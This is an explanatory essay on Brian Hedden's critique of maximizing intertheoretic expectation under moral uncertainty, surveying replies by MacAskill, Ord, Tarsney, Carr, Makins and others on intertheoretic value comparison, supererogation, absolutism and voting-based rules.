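# Brian Hedden's "Does MITE Make Right?" and the case against hedging under moral uncertainty

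## What is moral hedging, and which rule did Hedden set out to test?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true. A person can be morally uncertain even when she knows every relevant fact about the consequences of her choices. Philosophers ask whether, and how, her doubts should affect what she does. One answer is moral hedging, which means choosing an act because it limits how badly one might do across the moral theories one takes seriously. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued against the leading formal version of that answer and also doubted that anyone needs such a theory.

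Catholic theologians were already arguing over this question in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem late in the twentieth century, often with abortion in mind, and have discussed it steadily since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

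### A choice with all the facts in

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Suppose she knows every relevant fact about the consequences. She may still not know whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Hedden's own example is abortion. Someone might know exactly what would follow from having one and from not having one, and still be unsure whether it is permissible.

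Philosophers usually represent doubt in such cases with credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers from 0 to 1. If Alice thinks it somewhat more likely than not that she must donate, her credence in that claim might be 0.6. Some people balk at this because a basic moral claim is presumably either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it sounds odd to give utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximize total happiness, a 35% chance of being true. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that people plainly do have intermediate levels of confidence in moral claims. He does not think confidence alone is enough, though, since a Nazi's great confidence in his moral outlook should not excuse what he did because of it. Sepielli therefore prefers probabilities that do not depend on what any person believes. MacAskill and colleagues stay neutral on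 whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have, and their theory does not depend on the exact figures. Hedden uses a probability function that represents the agent's own state of belief.

### Three senses of "ought"

Hedden distinguishes three senses of "ought." Suppose your friend has a headache and you have a bottle of pills. You have good reason to think they are painkillers, but they are rat poison. What you objectively ought to do depends only on the facts, so you objectively ought not to give your friend the pills. What you subjectively ought to do depends on your descriptive beliefs, meaning your beliefs about non-moral matters such as what is in the bottle. Given those beliefs, offering the pills may be what you subjectively ought to do.

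Neither of these "oughts" depends on a person's moral uncertainty. If Alice is certain what the nets will do, her objective and subjective "oughts" coincide, and both depend on whether she has a duty to give, whatever she believes about it. Hedden therefore introduces a super-subjective "ought", which depends on both moral and descriptive uncertainty, so Alice's 0.6 would affect it directly.

Other authors use "subjective ought" differently from Hedden, to mean whatever a person believes she objectively ought to do. That usage fails to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It also conflicts with weighing risks, since the sensible choice under uncertainty can be one that the agent knows is not objectively best. Hedden allows that people may sometimes use "ought" in a way that takes moral doubt into account, and denies only that this sense matters for normative theory. MacAskill and colleagues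 in effect pose the super-subjective question when they ask which option is "appropriate", meaning the one that a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs and options would prefer.

### From expected value to MITE

The dominant theory of the subjective ought is expected value theory, and the rule Hedden tests extends it by one step. Expected moral value is

EMV(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | A) · V(Oᵢ)

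Here A is an act and the Oᵢ are its possible outcomes. P(Oᵢ | A) is the agent's credence that outcome Oᵢ comes about, given that she does A. V is a value function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how good or bad they are, and Σ is an instruction to add up the products. The agent subjectively ought to do the act with the highest total. (Hedden writes the formula in its "evidential" form and leaves aside the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, which has no bearing on his argument.)

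In the pill case, suppose that relief from the headache is worth 1, your friend's death −1,000, and keeping the bottle shut 0. Suppose also that this time your credence is 0.99 that the bottle holds painkillers and 0.01 that it holds rat poison. The expected moral value of offering the pills is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or −9.01, so you ought not to offer them even though they are very probably harmless. Offering them has the higher expected moral value only if your credence in rat poison is below 1 in 1,001.

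All of that takes place inside a single moral outlook. Someone torn between several theories has several value functions, one for each theory, and so several expected moral values for each act. The proposal is to average these as well:

IE(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · EMVᵢ(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) · Vᵢ(Oⱼ)

The Tᵢ are the moral theories the agent takes seriously, P(Tᵢ) is her credence in each, and EMVᵢ(A) is the expected moral value of A computed with that theory's value function Vᵢ. Her credences about outcomes stay the same, and only the values change between theories. Hedden calls the result the intertheoretic expectation. He calls the rule that one should do the act with the highest intertheoretic expectation MITE, for "Maximize InterTheoretic Expectation". Lockhart defended a version of it in a 2000 book, Jacob Ross in a 2006 article, and Andrew Sepielli in a 2009 article and his doctoral dissertation.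 Hedden described it as the dominant theory of the super-subjective ought at the time he wrote.

### Why the stakes seemed to matter

Hedden explains the rule's appeal with a case about abortion. A person is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better, morally, than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Call having the abortion A and not having it B. The calculation needs numbers, so suppose A is better than B by 1 on the first theory and B is better than A by 100 on the second. Setting B at zero on both theories gives the following.

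| | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Intertheoretic expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −100 | −48.49 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of A is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100), which is 48.49 below B. Someone who followed the more likely theory, a policy known as My Favourite Theory, would still choose A. She would do so even if the 100 were a million, because the size of the possible wrong doesn't affect her decision. Someone who follows MITE will choose A only if her credence in the second theory is below 1 in 101.

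An agent can also be too cautious. She might choose the act whose worst case, across all the theories she takes seriously, is least bad. In this example she would choose B, but she would still choose B if her credence in the second theory were one in a million, whereas under MITE A would then win by almost the full point. Hedden grants that MITE has the advantage over both policies, since it accounts for both how confident the agent is in each theory and how good or bad the act would be if that theory were true.

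MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, use the same 51/49 split for a different dispute, over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. One option is to harm many people seriously to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This is marginally better than standing by if the distinction between acts and omissions has no moral importance, but gravely wrong if it does. They think it would be morally reckless to choose this option because one leans slightly towards the view that the distinction is unimportant. Sepielli draws an analogy with ordinary risk. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and a million-dollar device could deflect it if work starts now. Everyone should agree to build it, although the money will almost certainly be wasted. If a small chance of catastrophe can justify that expense, then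 perhaps some chance that killing animals for food is wrong can justify giving up meat.

Hedging can also lead to an act that is not best on any theory the agent believes might be true. MacAskill and Ord describe Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial leaves her with a welfare level of 50 and lets Charlotte die. Giving it all to Charlotte brings her to 100 and lets Anne die. Splitting it leaves each of them at 49. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. If the welfare totals serve as the values, treating Anne alone scores 50 on either view. Treating Charlotte alone scores 0 or 100, for an average of 50. Splitting the vial scores 49 or 98, for an average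 of 73.5. Splitting it looks like the sensible thing to do, even though Susan can be certain that it is slightly wrong and could never arrive at it by picking one theory and following it.

These sums assume that the two moral views' values can be put on a common scale. In Susan's case there is some reason to do this, because the two views plausibly agree about how much Anne's welfare is worth. In the abortion case the 1 and the 100 are simply stipulated, and if the 100 were 1, A would win by 0.02. The intuition that B is the safer choice comes from words like "slightly" and "monstrous". Whether anything entitles an agent to turn those words into numbers on a common scale is a further question, known as the problem of comparing theories. Hedden grants the intuition to set up the rule and later withdraws it.

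### MITE and MEC

Most later writers call the rule "maximize expected choiceworthiness", or MEC. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory, and it replaces value in the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses MEC as a collective name for the views of Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli and their successors, and in that loose sense MITE and MEC are the same.

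MacAskill and Ord apply the rule more narrowly, only where every theory in play gives quantities of choiceworthiness and those quantities are comparable across theories. They write that expected choiceworthiness is undefined if either condition fails. The definition in the 2020 book is similarly limited to cases in which "we can determine the expected choiceworthiness of different options". For other cases, MacAskill and colleagues propose different procedures, some modelled on voting.

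Within those limits, MEC uses the same arithmetic as MITE, but MITE is meant to apply more generally. Hedden tests it as a framework that should be able to advise anyone with a reasonable spread of moral credences, so a theory that does not fit the formula is a counterexample to it. The same theory would fall outside MEC's conditions, which makes MEC harder to refute but also limits its usefulness to cases where those conditions hold.

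### The plan of the 2016 paper

In the first of his paper's two parts, Hedden raises two problems for MITE. Moral theories seem to share no scale for comparing what is at stake, and some theories, such as those on which the best act goes beyond duty, cannot be put in terms of expected value. He calls the proposal "unworkable" at the outset, but when he introduces the two problems he says, more mildly, that they show its ambitions must be scaled back. He considers MITE, or some slight variant of it, "the only game in town" for anyone who wants a formal theory of the super-subjective ought, so he thinks its failure would cast serious doubt on the prospects for any such theory.

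In the second part, Hedden questions the whole project. Philosophers had reasons for wanting a subjective ought alongside the objective one, and he asks whether those reasons carry over to a super-subjective ought. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his case covers only the comparison problem. He is much less sure of this second part than of the first, calling the argument tentative and his discussion "brief and speculative", and conceding that the case is not watertight. In the published abstract, however, Hedden (2016) drops this caution and declares the search for a theory of decision-making under normative uncertainty "doomed to failure". He ends the paper by placing the burden of proof on those who want such a theory, who would first have to show what purpose a super-subjective ought is supposed to serve.

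## Can value be compared across moral theories?

The simplest kind of moral theory ranks acts and gambles from better to worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to turn such a ranking into numbers if it satisfies certain axioms. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C, and ranks getting B for certain as equal to a coin toss between A and C. Then B's number must lie halfway between the other two. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 fit the ranking, but 1,000, 500 and 0 fit it equally well, and so do 3, 2 and 1. In general, if a value function V represents a theory, so does aV + b, for any positive number a and any number b.

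The constant b makes no difference to MITE, because adding a constant to all of one theory's values changes the intertheoretic expectation of every act equally. But changing the multiplier a can reverse which act MITE favors. In the 51/49 abortion example, A was 100 worse than B on the second theory. Dividing all of that theory's numbers by 100 leaves its ranking of acts and gambles the same, but A's intertheoretic expectation is now 0.02 higher than B's instead of 48.49 lower. So applying MITE requires an exchange rate between theories as well as the agent's credences and the theories' rankings. Hedden argues that there is no principled way to choose that rate.

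### Totalism and Averagism

Hedden's main example involves two similar theories. On Totalism, a population is better the greater its total happiness, and on Averagism, the greater its average happiness. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which now stands at x. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, while average happiness would fall by x/2. If these totals and averages serve as the values, MITE favours the policy whenever the agent's credence in Totalism is above about one in 12 billion, a result Hedden calls crazy.

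An obvious fix is to multiply Averagism's values by a large number. With a multiplier of 12 billion, the loss on Averagism becomes 6 billion x and the two theories are evenly matched in this case, but not if the population grows by a different amount.

| New population (average halved) | Change on Totalism | Change on Averagism, × 12 billion | Averagism prevails if its credence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
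| 18 billion | +3 billion x | −6 billion x | 1/3 |
| 24 billion | +6 billion x | −6 billion x | 1/2 |
| 48 billion | +18 billion x | −6 billion x | 3/4 |

For any multiplier k, an agent divided evenly between the theories should accept the policy only if the new population would exceed 12 billion plus k. Choosing a multiplier therefore means choosing the population above which the agent should accept the policy. With no multiplier, that threshold is 12 billion and one. Below 12 billion, total happiness falls too, so both theories count against the policy. Hedden finds it natural that Totalism should outweigh Averagism for very large increases in population, and the reverse for small ones, but he objects that nothing in either theory determines where the change occurs.

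Not everyone shares his reaction to the first calculation. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord studied such cases at length, and according to MacAskill and colleagues, they are inclined to accept that Totalism swamps Averagism, which means it settles the verdict almost regardless of how little credence it has. But accepting this doesn't explain why the multiplier should be 1.

### Equal stakes and shared anchors

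Lockhart proposed treating every theory as having the same amount at stake in every choice. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories gives the best available option the same high number on each theory and the worst available option the same low number. In the abortion example, A would score 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and B the reverse. A's expected value is then 0.51 and B's is 0.49, so the principle favors A. With only two options, it always favors the one with more credence behind it, and the difference between "slightly better" and "monstrous" has no effect.

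Hedden imagines someone who could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by about the equivalent of a hangnail. Lockhart's principle rules out in advance that this choice matters more on Totalism than on Averagism. Hedden argues that nothing supports treating the stakes as equal, though he does not claim that they are higher on Totalism, since he denies that such comparisons make sense. Equalizing the theories' best and worst *conceivable* acts instead would not help, because on utilitarianism acts can get better or worse without limit, and on some other theories no act matters very much.

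MacAskill and colleagues believe in intertheoretic comparisons, but they reject this method too. They compare two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts each animal as half a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first view and 500 on the second, while a world of 100 humans alone is worth 100 on both. If we rescale the views so that their best and worst options match, the 100 humans alone are still worth 100 on the first view but only 20 on the second. Extending moral concern to animals would then mean caring less about humans.

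Sepielli's 2009 proposal, which he has since withdrawn, starts from something the theories have in common. Take three worlds with one inhabitant each, at happiness levels 10, 4 and 2. On both Totalism and Averagism, the gap in value between the first and second is three times the gap between the second and third. Sepielli would assign these worlds the same three numbers on both theories, say 10, 4 and 2, and work out all other values from there.

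The theories also agree about the ratio for worlds with two inhabitants at the same three levels. If the one-person worlds are the anchor, the two-person worlds get values of 20, 8 and 4 on Totalism but 10, 4 and 2 on Averagism. If the two-person worlds are the anchor, the theories assign different values to the one-person worlds. The proposal requires the values to match in both sets, which is a contradiction. It also brings back the original problem, because anchoring on worlds with n inhabitants is the same as multiplying Averagism by n. MacAskill and colleagues found the same fault when they compared utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which benefits to the worse off count for more. The exchange rate nearly doubled depending on whether the people saved had already lived 16 years or 64.

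### Working backwards from judgments about hedging

Jacob Ross suggested defining comparisons by their practical consequences. In his example, a diner choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap is unsure whether Peter Singer's view of animals or a traditional one is correct. Saying that the difference in value between the meals is 100 times as great on Singer's view as on the traditional one means, among other things, that the wrap is the more rational choice only if the diner's credence in Singer's view is above 0.01.

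Hedden considers this circular if MITE is supposed to tell people what they super-subjectively ought to do, because the method takes facts of that kind as its input. He allows that MITE might have the more modest role of making a person's judgments about hedging consistent with each other. Stefan Riedener has a theorem to this effect. Suppose that someone's judgments about what morally uncertain agents ought to do satisfy certain decision-theoretic axioms, and that each theory's ranking does too. Then there are value functions for the theories such that one act is super-subjectively better than another exactly when it has a higher intertheoretic expectation.

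Hedden compares this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a society's preferences and those of its members all satisfy the standard axioms, then, given some further assumptions, one can choose utility functions for the members whose weighted sum represents the society's preferences. Hedden, who has utilitarian sympathies, wanted to start with individuals' preferences and work out what is better for society, but Harsanyi's theorem requires the social ranking as an input. Riedener's theorem likewise requires the super-subjective ranking, and Hedden says he has few if any intuitions about that, except perhaps where one theory has nearly all the credence. He thinks ordinary decision theory is in a better position because people already have plenty of preferences for it to organize.

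Harsanyi also has the advantage that evidence can support comparisons between people. Two patients who undergo the same painful operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity are probably suffering about equally. Hedden doubts that any similar evidence exists for comparing moral theories.

Hedden's report about his own intuitions is open to challenge. Many readers do feel that B is the right choice in the 51/49 case, and Hedden relied on that reaction to make MITE attractive. But this judgment provides very little information for Riedener's method. If B is better at those credences, it follows only that the gap between the acts is at least 1.04 times as large on the second theory as on the first. To get a ratio of 100, one would have to judge that A becomes the better choice exactly when credence in the second theory falls below 1 in 101, and it is hard to believe that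 anyone has such a precise intuition.

MacAskill and colleagues object instead to the constructivist idea behind the method, which they attribute to Ross and Riedener. On this view, comparisons between theories hold *because of* facts about what morally uncertain people ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. They agree that she should donate, but they think this seems right only because it is already clear that more is at stake on Singer's view. A constructivist can reply that no fact about the stakes is prior to the facts about what Kate ought to do. This reply avoids the objection but makes the method depend entirely on judgments that Hedden says he lacks.

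### Clear cases and a common scale

In chapter 5 of their book, MacAskill and colleagues quote Hedden's population example and reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. Other comparisons seem obvious to them. If animals have rights like ours, killing them is much more seriously wrong than if they don't. The two utilitarians who disagree about animals surely attach the same value to saving a human life. Everyone also understands the remark that Jane thinks sex outside marriage is abominable, while James thinks it is only slightly wrong.

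A sceptic could say that such remarks only describe where an act falls in each person's own ranking. Jane, for example, puts extramarital sex nearer to murder than James does. MacAskill and colleagues answer that positions in a ranking couldn't explain why hedging seems sensible in these cases. This will persuade readers who already find hedging sensible, but Hedden came to doubt that intuition. The two utilitarians are a better example. They disagree only about animals, so it would be strange to insist that a human life might be worth more to one of them than to the other.

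MacAskill and colleagues answer the rescaling argument by saying that there can be more to a theory than its ranking. Consider Sophie, who thinks that everyone's welfare matters but that her friends and family matter more. She comes to believe that everyone matters equally. She might have decided that her relationships add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she might have decided that she stands in a morally important relationship to every human being, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. The two resulting theories rank every act and gamble identically, but MacAskill and colleagues consider them different theories. More is at stake on the second, which they call an amplified version of the first. They suggest that disappointment would fit the first change, while the second might call for wonder.

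MacAskill and colleagues explain amplification by analogy with a debate about physical quantities. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are fundamentally relations between objects, such as one object's being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has its own amount of mass and that the relations follow from those amounts. If absolutists are right, a world in which everything had twice its actual mass would differ from ours, even though the mass relations between objects would be the same. MacAskill and colleagues propose that choiceworthiness is likewise an intrinsic property of options that comes in amounts. Comparing two theories then means comparing the amount an option would have if one theory were true with the amount it would have if the other were. On this account, dividing the second theory's numbers by 100 while holding the scale fixed produces a different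 theory, one on which less is at stake.

That would answer Hedden's claim that comparisons lack any basis, but it requires fairly substantial metaphysical commitments. MacAskill and colleagues think anyone who accepts moral facts should be willing to accept moral properties too. They concede that theories tied to the rival, relational view of value may not be comparable with the rest. They also say that comparisons are sometimes "unobvious or perhaps impossible".

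The account is less helpful for working out which comparisons are true. "Averagism" now names infinitely many theories, one for each multiplier, and the agent must divide her credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues say she should do this much as she would settle any other moral question, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, and changing her earlier beliefs as little as possible. This works well for Sophie, whose previous view gives her a starting point, but it is much harder to apply to Hedden's agent. MITE would in effect use the average of the multipliers she takes seriously, weighted by her credence in each, so the extreme ones dominate. If 99% of her credence in Averagism went to a multiplier of 1 and 1% to a multiplier of 12 billion, the average would be about 120 million, nearly all of it due to the 1%. MacAskill and colleagues themselves remark, in criticizing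 a rival account, that the rival would need to pick a population size to put these two theories on one scale, and that it is hard to see how to do so without being arbitrary.

They also deny that swamping counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would infer from this that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed. The analogy is a good answer to the charge that Hedden's first result is crazy. His charge of arbitrariness is harder to meet, because everyone could agree how bad the end of the world would be, whereas the multiplier for Averagism is itself in dispute.

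### Comparisons within families of theories

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, makes a more limited proposal. He describes Clara, who is certain that she should bring about the best consequences and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good in itself as well. She has credence p in the theory that only pleasure counts and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. Tarsney measures pleasure in "hedons" and defines an "aestheton" as the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory. The expected value of an option O is then

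EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) · aesthetons(O)

Suppose p is 0.6. An option that yields 4 hedons and 12 aesthetons has an expected value of 4 + 0.4 × 12, or 8.8, so Clara should prefer an option that yields 10 hedons and no beauty. The exchange rate between pleasure and beauty comes from the second theory. It carries over to the first because Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure.

Tarsney calls a group of theories a comparability class if they share enough content for value to be compared across them. Some classes allow only rough comparisons. For example, if a theory gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's, it may be unclear whether it gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does or gives everyone else less. Tarsney thinks the weight it gives the badly off should still be between one and two times the weight utilitarianism gives them,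 which is enough to settle many choices.

MacAskill and colleagues object that exchange rates can conflict. Suppose a hedon is worth one unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth one aestheton on another, and an aestheton is worth two hedons on a third. No common scale fits all three. Tarsney's full account requires the agent to have some belief that explains the mismatch, and MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what a sceptic denies. Hedden's example is also awkward for Tarsney. Happiness is the only good on both Totalism and Averagism, but on Averagism the value of making one person happier depends on how many other people there are, so the theories' shared content does not fix a multiplier for converting between them.

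Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be "few, small, and far between", and he has no general solution for comparing, say, utilitarianism with absolute moral prohibitions. But he denies that this is a reason never to hedge. Someone may find her duties to her country and to a sick relative incomparable even within a single moral outlook, yet no one concludes from this that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns. He thinks the important distinction is between doubts that permit comparison and doubts that don't, which is not the same as the distinction between factual and moral doubt. This seems right as an argument against a complete ban on hedging, but it doesn't refute Hedden's claim that MITE cannot serve as a general framework.

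### Changing what the numbers measure

In her 2020 article "Normative Uncertainty without Theories", Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories by leaving them out. She explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that the agent assigns credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy an act really is, whichever theory is true. One hypothesis might be that the act is acceptable but nothing to applaud, and another that it is "downright monstrous". The agent stipulates how far apart these possibilities are and averages over them.

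Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that value comparisons need justification even when theories are removed. In the abortion example, an agent who stipulates that "monstrous" is 100 times as far from neutral as "slightly better" still needs some reason to think that her 49% credence is in a hypothesis with that ratio. Aboodi does not reject Carr's method, however, and argues that agents can still use it.

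Carr admits that every proposed solution faces objections, some significant, but she is optimistic that one will succeed. She also allows that two theories with precise values might be only imprecisely comparable, and represents this with a range of exchange rates instead of one. Suppose every multiplier for Averagism between 6 billion and 24 billion were admissible. An agent evenly divided between the theories should then reject Hedden's policy if the new population would be below 18 billion and accept it if the new population would be above 36 billion. Between those sizes, the verdict would depend on the multiplier. This is less arbitrary than a single crossover point, although someone still has to defend the ends of the range.

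Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces the difficulty to the question that MEC's defenders ask. They ask how much value an option has according to a theory. Makins would have the agent ask how much she would desire the option, supposing that the theory were true. She then maximizes

ED(A) = Σⱼ d(A | Tⱼ) · P(Tⱼ)

where d(A | Tⱼ) is the strength of that desire. Since all the desires belong to one person, there is only one scale.

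Makins imagines a lottery winner with 0.4 credence in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that favours family. Giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the other, while giving to relatives is worth 10 and 60. Under MEC, the charity scores 424 and the relatives 40. But suppose that the winner, imagining the impartial theory to be true, would have a desire of strength only 35 to give to the charity, and that her other desires match the theories' numbers. If her desires replace the theories' values in the calculation, the relatives score 40 and the charity 38. Makins regards this as an advantage, because a high-stakes theory can dominate the calculation only if the agent would care about it that much.

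Richard Bradley has argued that one cannot meaningfully compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins answers that people do this whenever they want to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it rains. The proposal also meets one of Hedden's complaints, since people have desires before they do any decision theory. However, Makins stays neutral on whether value itself is comparable across theories, and the resulting "ought" concerns how well an agent serves her own ends. An agent who would hardly care if a demanding theory were true may largely disregard it without being irrational. Makins accepts this and says that she may still deserve moral criticism. Hedden's target was an "ought" that would guide a conscientious person in responding to her moral doubts, and that still requires a way to compare value across theories, which Makins does not provide.

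## Can any rule handle theories that do not fit the formula?

Even an agreed exchange rate between moral theories would not help with a theory that has no value function to convert. Hedden thinks many theories worth taking seriously are like this. His main example is an options theory, which permits acts that are less than the best and treats the best act as supererogatory (good beyond duty). Many people think giving much of one's income to charity is admirable but not required.

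### Permission to do less than the best

Suppose an options theory ranks outcomes the same way utilitarianism does but requires people to give only $1,000 to charity. If MITE's formula represents this theory with utilitarian values, it can't distinguish the theory from utilitarianism. Someone certain of the options theory would then have to give as much as possible, even though the theory doesn't require it.

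Ross and Sepielli suggested deriving a different set of numbers from the theory's recommendations. We imagine an agent who always prefers to act as the theory recommends, then work out which value function would represent her preferences. Hedden replies that there may be no such function. Suppose a theory leaves someone free to give $1,000 or to save it, and she can give either online, so that the money arrives at once, or by slow post. The theory permits saving whether the alternative is giving online or giving by post, so a value function would have to score saving equal to each, which would make the two ways of giving equal too. But the theory ranks giving online above giving by post, because anyone who gives should get the money there sooner if it costs nothing extra.

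Leaving out the post does not solve the problem. If giving scores higher than saving, anyone certain of the theory has to give. If the two score equally, any other theory can break the tie. Hedden's example is mild egoism, on which saving is slightly better. With credence 0.999 in the options theory and 0.001 in an egoism that puts saving one point ahead, saving has the higher expected score, by 0.001.

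Breaking a tie this way is defensible. MacAskill and colleagues accept a principle they call Dominance, under which an act is more appropriate if it is better on some theories and equally good on all the others. The problem is scoring giving and saving as a tie when giving is better on the options theory.

In reply, MacAskill and colleagues say that the difficulty depends on what makes an act supererogatory. On some accounts, giving and saving are equally choiceworthy, but giving is also praiseworthy, or does better on reasons that concern other people. Neither difference affects choiceworthiness, so neither matters to MEC. "Strength of Reasons" accounts are harder to fit into MEC. On these, there is more reason to give than to save, but not so much more that giving is obligatory. MacAskill and colleagues find such accounts implausible, and advise anyone who accepts one to treat giving as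 more choiceworthy. They admit that this can look problematic, because if only the most appropriate act is rationally permissible, a person certain of such a theory would know that both acts were morally permissible but that only one was rationally permissible. They suggest that a separate theory might cover permissibility, but do not attempt one.

Most of Hedden's point still holds. The first two kinds of account score giving and saving equally, so even a slight credence in egoism still decides between them. They also don't solve the problem of giving by post, because saving would still have to tie with both ways of giving. The third kind can rank giving online first, giving by post second and saving last, but only by leaving the permission to save out of the calculation.

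### Absolute prohibitions

An absolutist theory forbids some acts no matter how large the benefit. Hedden considers one that forbids taking any risk of murder. It ranks rescuing someone above the status quo and the status quo above murder, but ranks every gamble between rescue and murder below the status quo, however small the chance of murder. This ranking violates the Continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one.

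Finite scores cannot represent an absolute ban on risking murder. If the rescue scores 1, the status quo 0 and murder −1,000,000, then a gamble that ends in murder with probability p and in rescue otherwise is worth (1 − p) − 1,000,000p, which is above zero whenever p is below 1 in 1,000,001. Any other finite score for murder would also permit some small risk. A score of minus infinity would permit none, but an infinite loss multiplied by any credence above zero is still infinite, so someone with a one-in-a-billion credence in absolutism would have to obey it. And if two absolutist theories between them prohibited every available act, every act would score minus infinity and MITE could not choose among them.

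Hedden mentions technical devices that might handle the infinities, such as value functions that change with the context. He objects that different devices would lead to different advice, and that it is hard to see what would justify choosing one over another. He grants that each moral theory may fit some formal framework, but MITE needs a single framework that fits them all.

MacAskill and colleagues concede much of this. They treat Kant's ethics as a theory that only ranks acts. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Anyone with some credence in Kant's theory therefore cannot apply MEC to all the theories she takes seriously. This probably describes most people who have thought about ethics, so MEC alone would seldom be enough. In response, MacAskill and colleagues propose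 different rules for different kinds of theory.

### Following one theory

Hedden called MITE the only game in town, but he noted one exception to his claim that theories need a common currency, which is that My Favourite Theory works without one. He said he had no space to argue against that rule. It can also accommodate options, since it permits an agent to save her money if her favorite theory is an options theory.

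Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's version adds that if the favorite theory permits several acts, the next most credible theory decides between them. This keeps an agent from choosing an act that might be wrong over one that certainly isn't, but it also brings back Hedden's problem with egoism. If mild egoism is the only other theory she takes seriously, she has to save, however little credence she gives it.

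The main objection to My Favourite Theory is that its advice can change when someone subdivides a theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent who could kill one person to save ten. She has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a view that forbids it. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3 credence. Her favorite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, although both versions of utilitarianism still permit it.

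Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. But this test divides theories very finely. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, an agent has 0.02 credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ from one another only in rare cases. All 98 require her to choose an equal distribution rather than a slightly larger total benefit. Under My Favourite Theory, she must follow utilitarianism and choose the larger total, though she is 98% confident that this is wrong.

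### Using rankings only

MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method, the Borda rule, for theories that rank acts but give no measure of how much better one act is than another. An act gets one point from a theory for each act the theory ranks below it. The agent multiplies these points by her credence in the theory and adds up the results across theories.

One of their examples concerns a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). Suppose her credences are 0.4 in a utilitarian theory, 0.35 in a theory based on duties and 0.25 in common-sense morality (these numbers differ from theirs).

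| | Utilitarian: A > B > C (0.4) | Duty-based: C > B > A (0.35) | Common sense: B > C > A (0.25) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B: retrial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| C: acquit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The retrial wins, although it comes first only on the theory in which she has the least credence. Under My Favourite Theory she would convict, which is the worst option on theories that together have 0.6 of her credence.

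The retrial would also win a head-to-head vote against either alternative. Many voting theorists favor methods that always choose such an option when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for moral uncertainty because, unlike the Borda rule, they can lead an agent who becomes more confident in a theory to choose an act that is worse according to that theory.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a bystander who can do nothing, flick a switch to divert a runaway train from five people to one, or push a large man in front of it. Given her credences, flicking the switch comes first. But if she can flick it to the left or to the right, and counts these as two options, doing nothing comes first. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that "left" and "right" split the size of the original option.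 The result then depends on the sizes. If all three options are equally large, flicking the switch comes first. If pushing the man has a size of 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, doing nothing comes first, with the same credences and rankings. Someone has to justify the sizes, much as someone had to justify the multiplier for Averagism.

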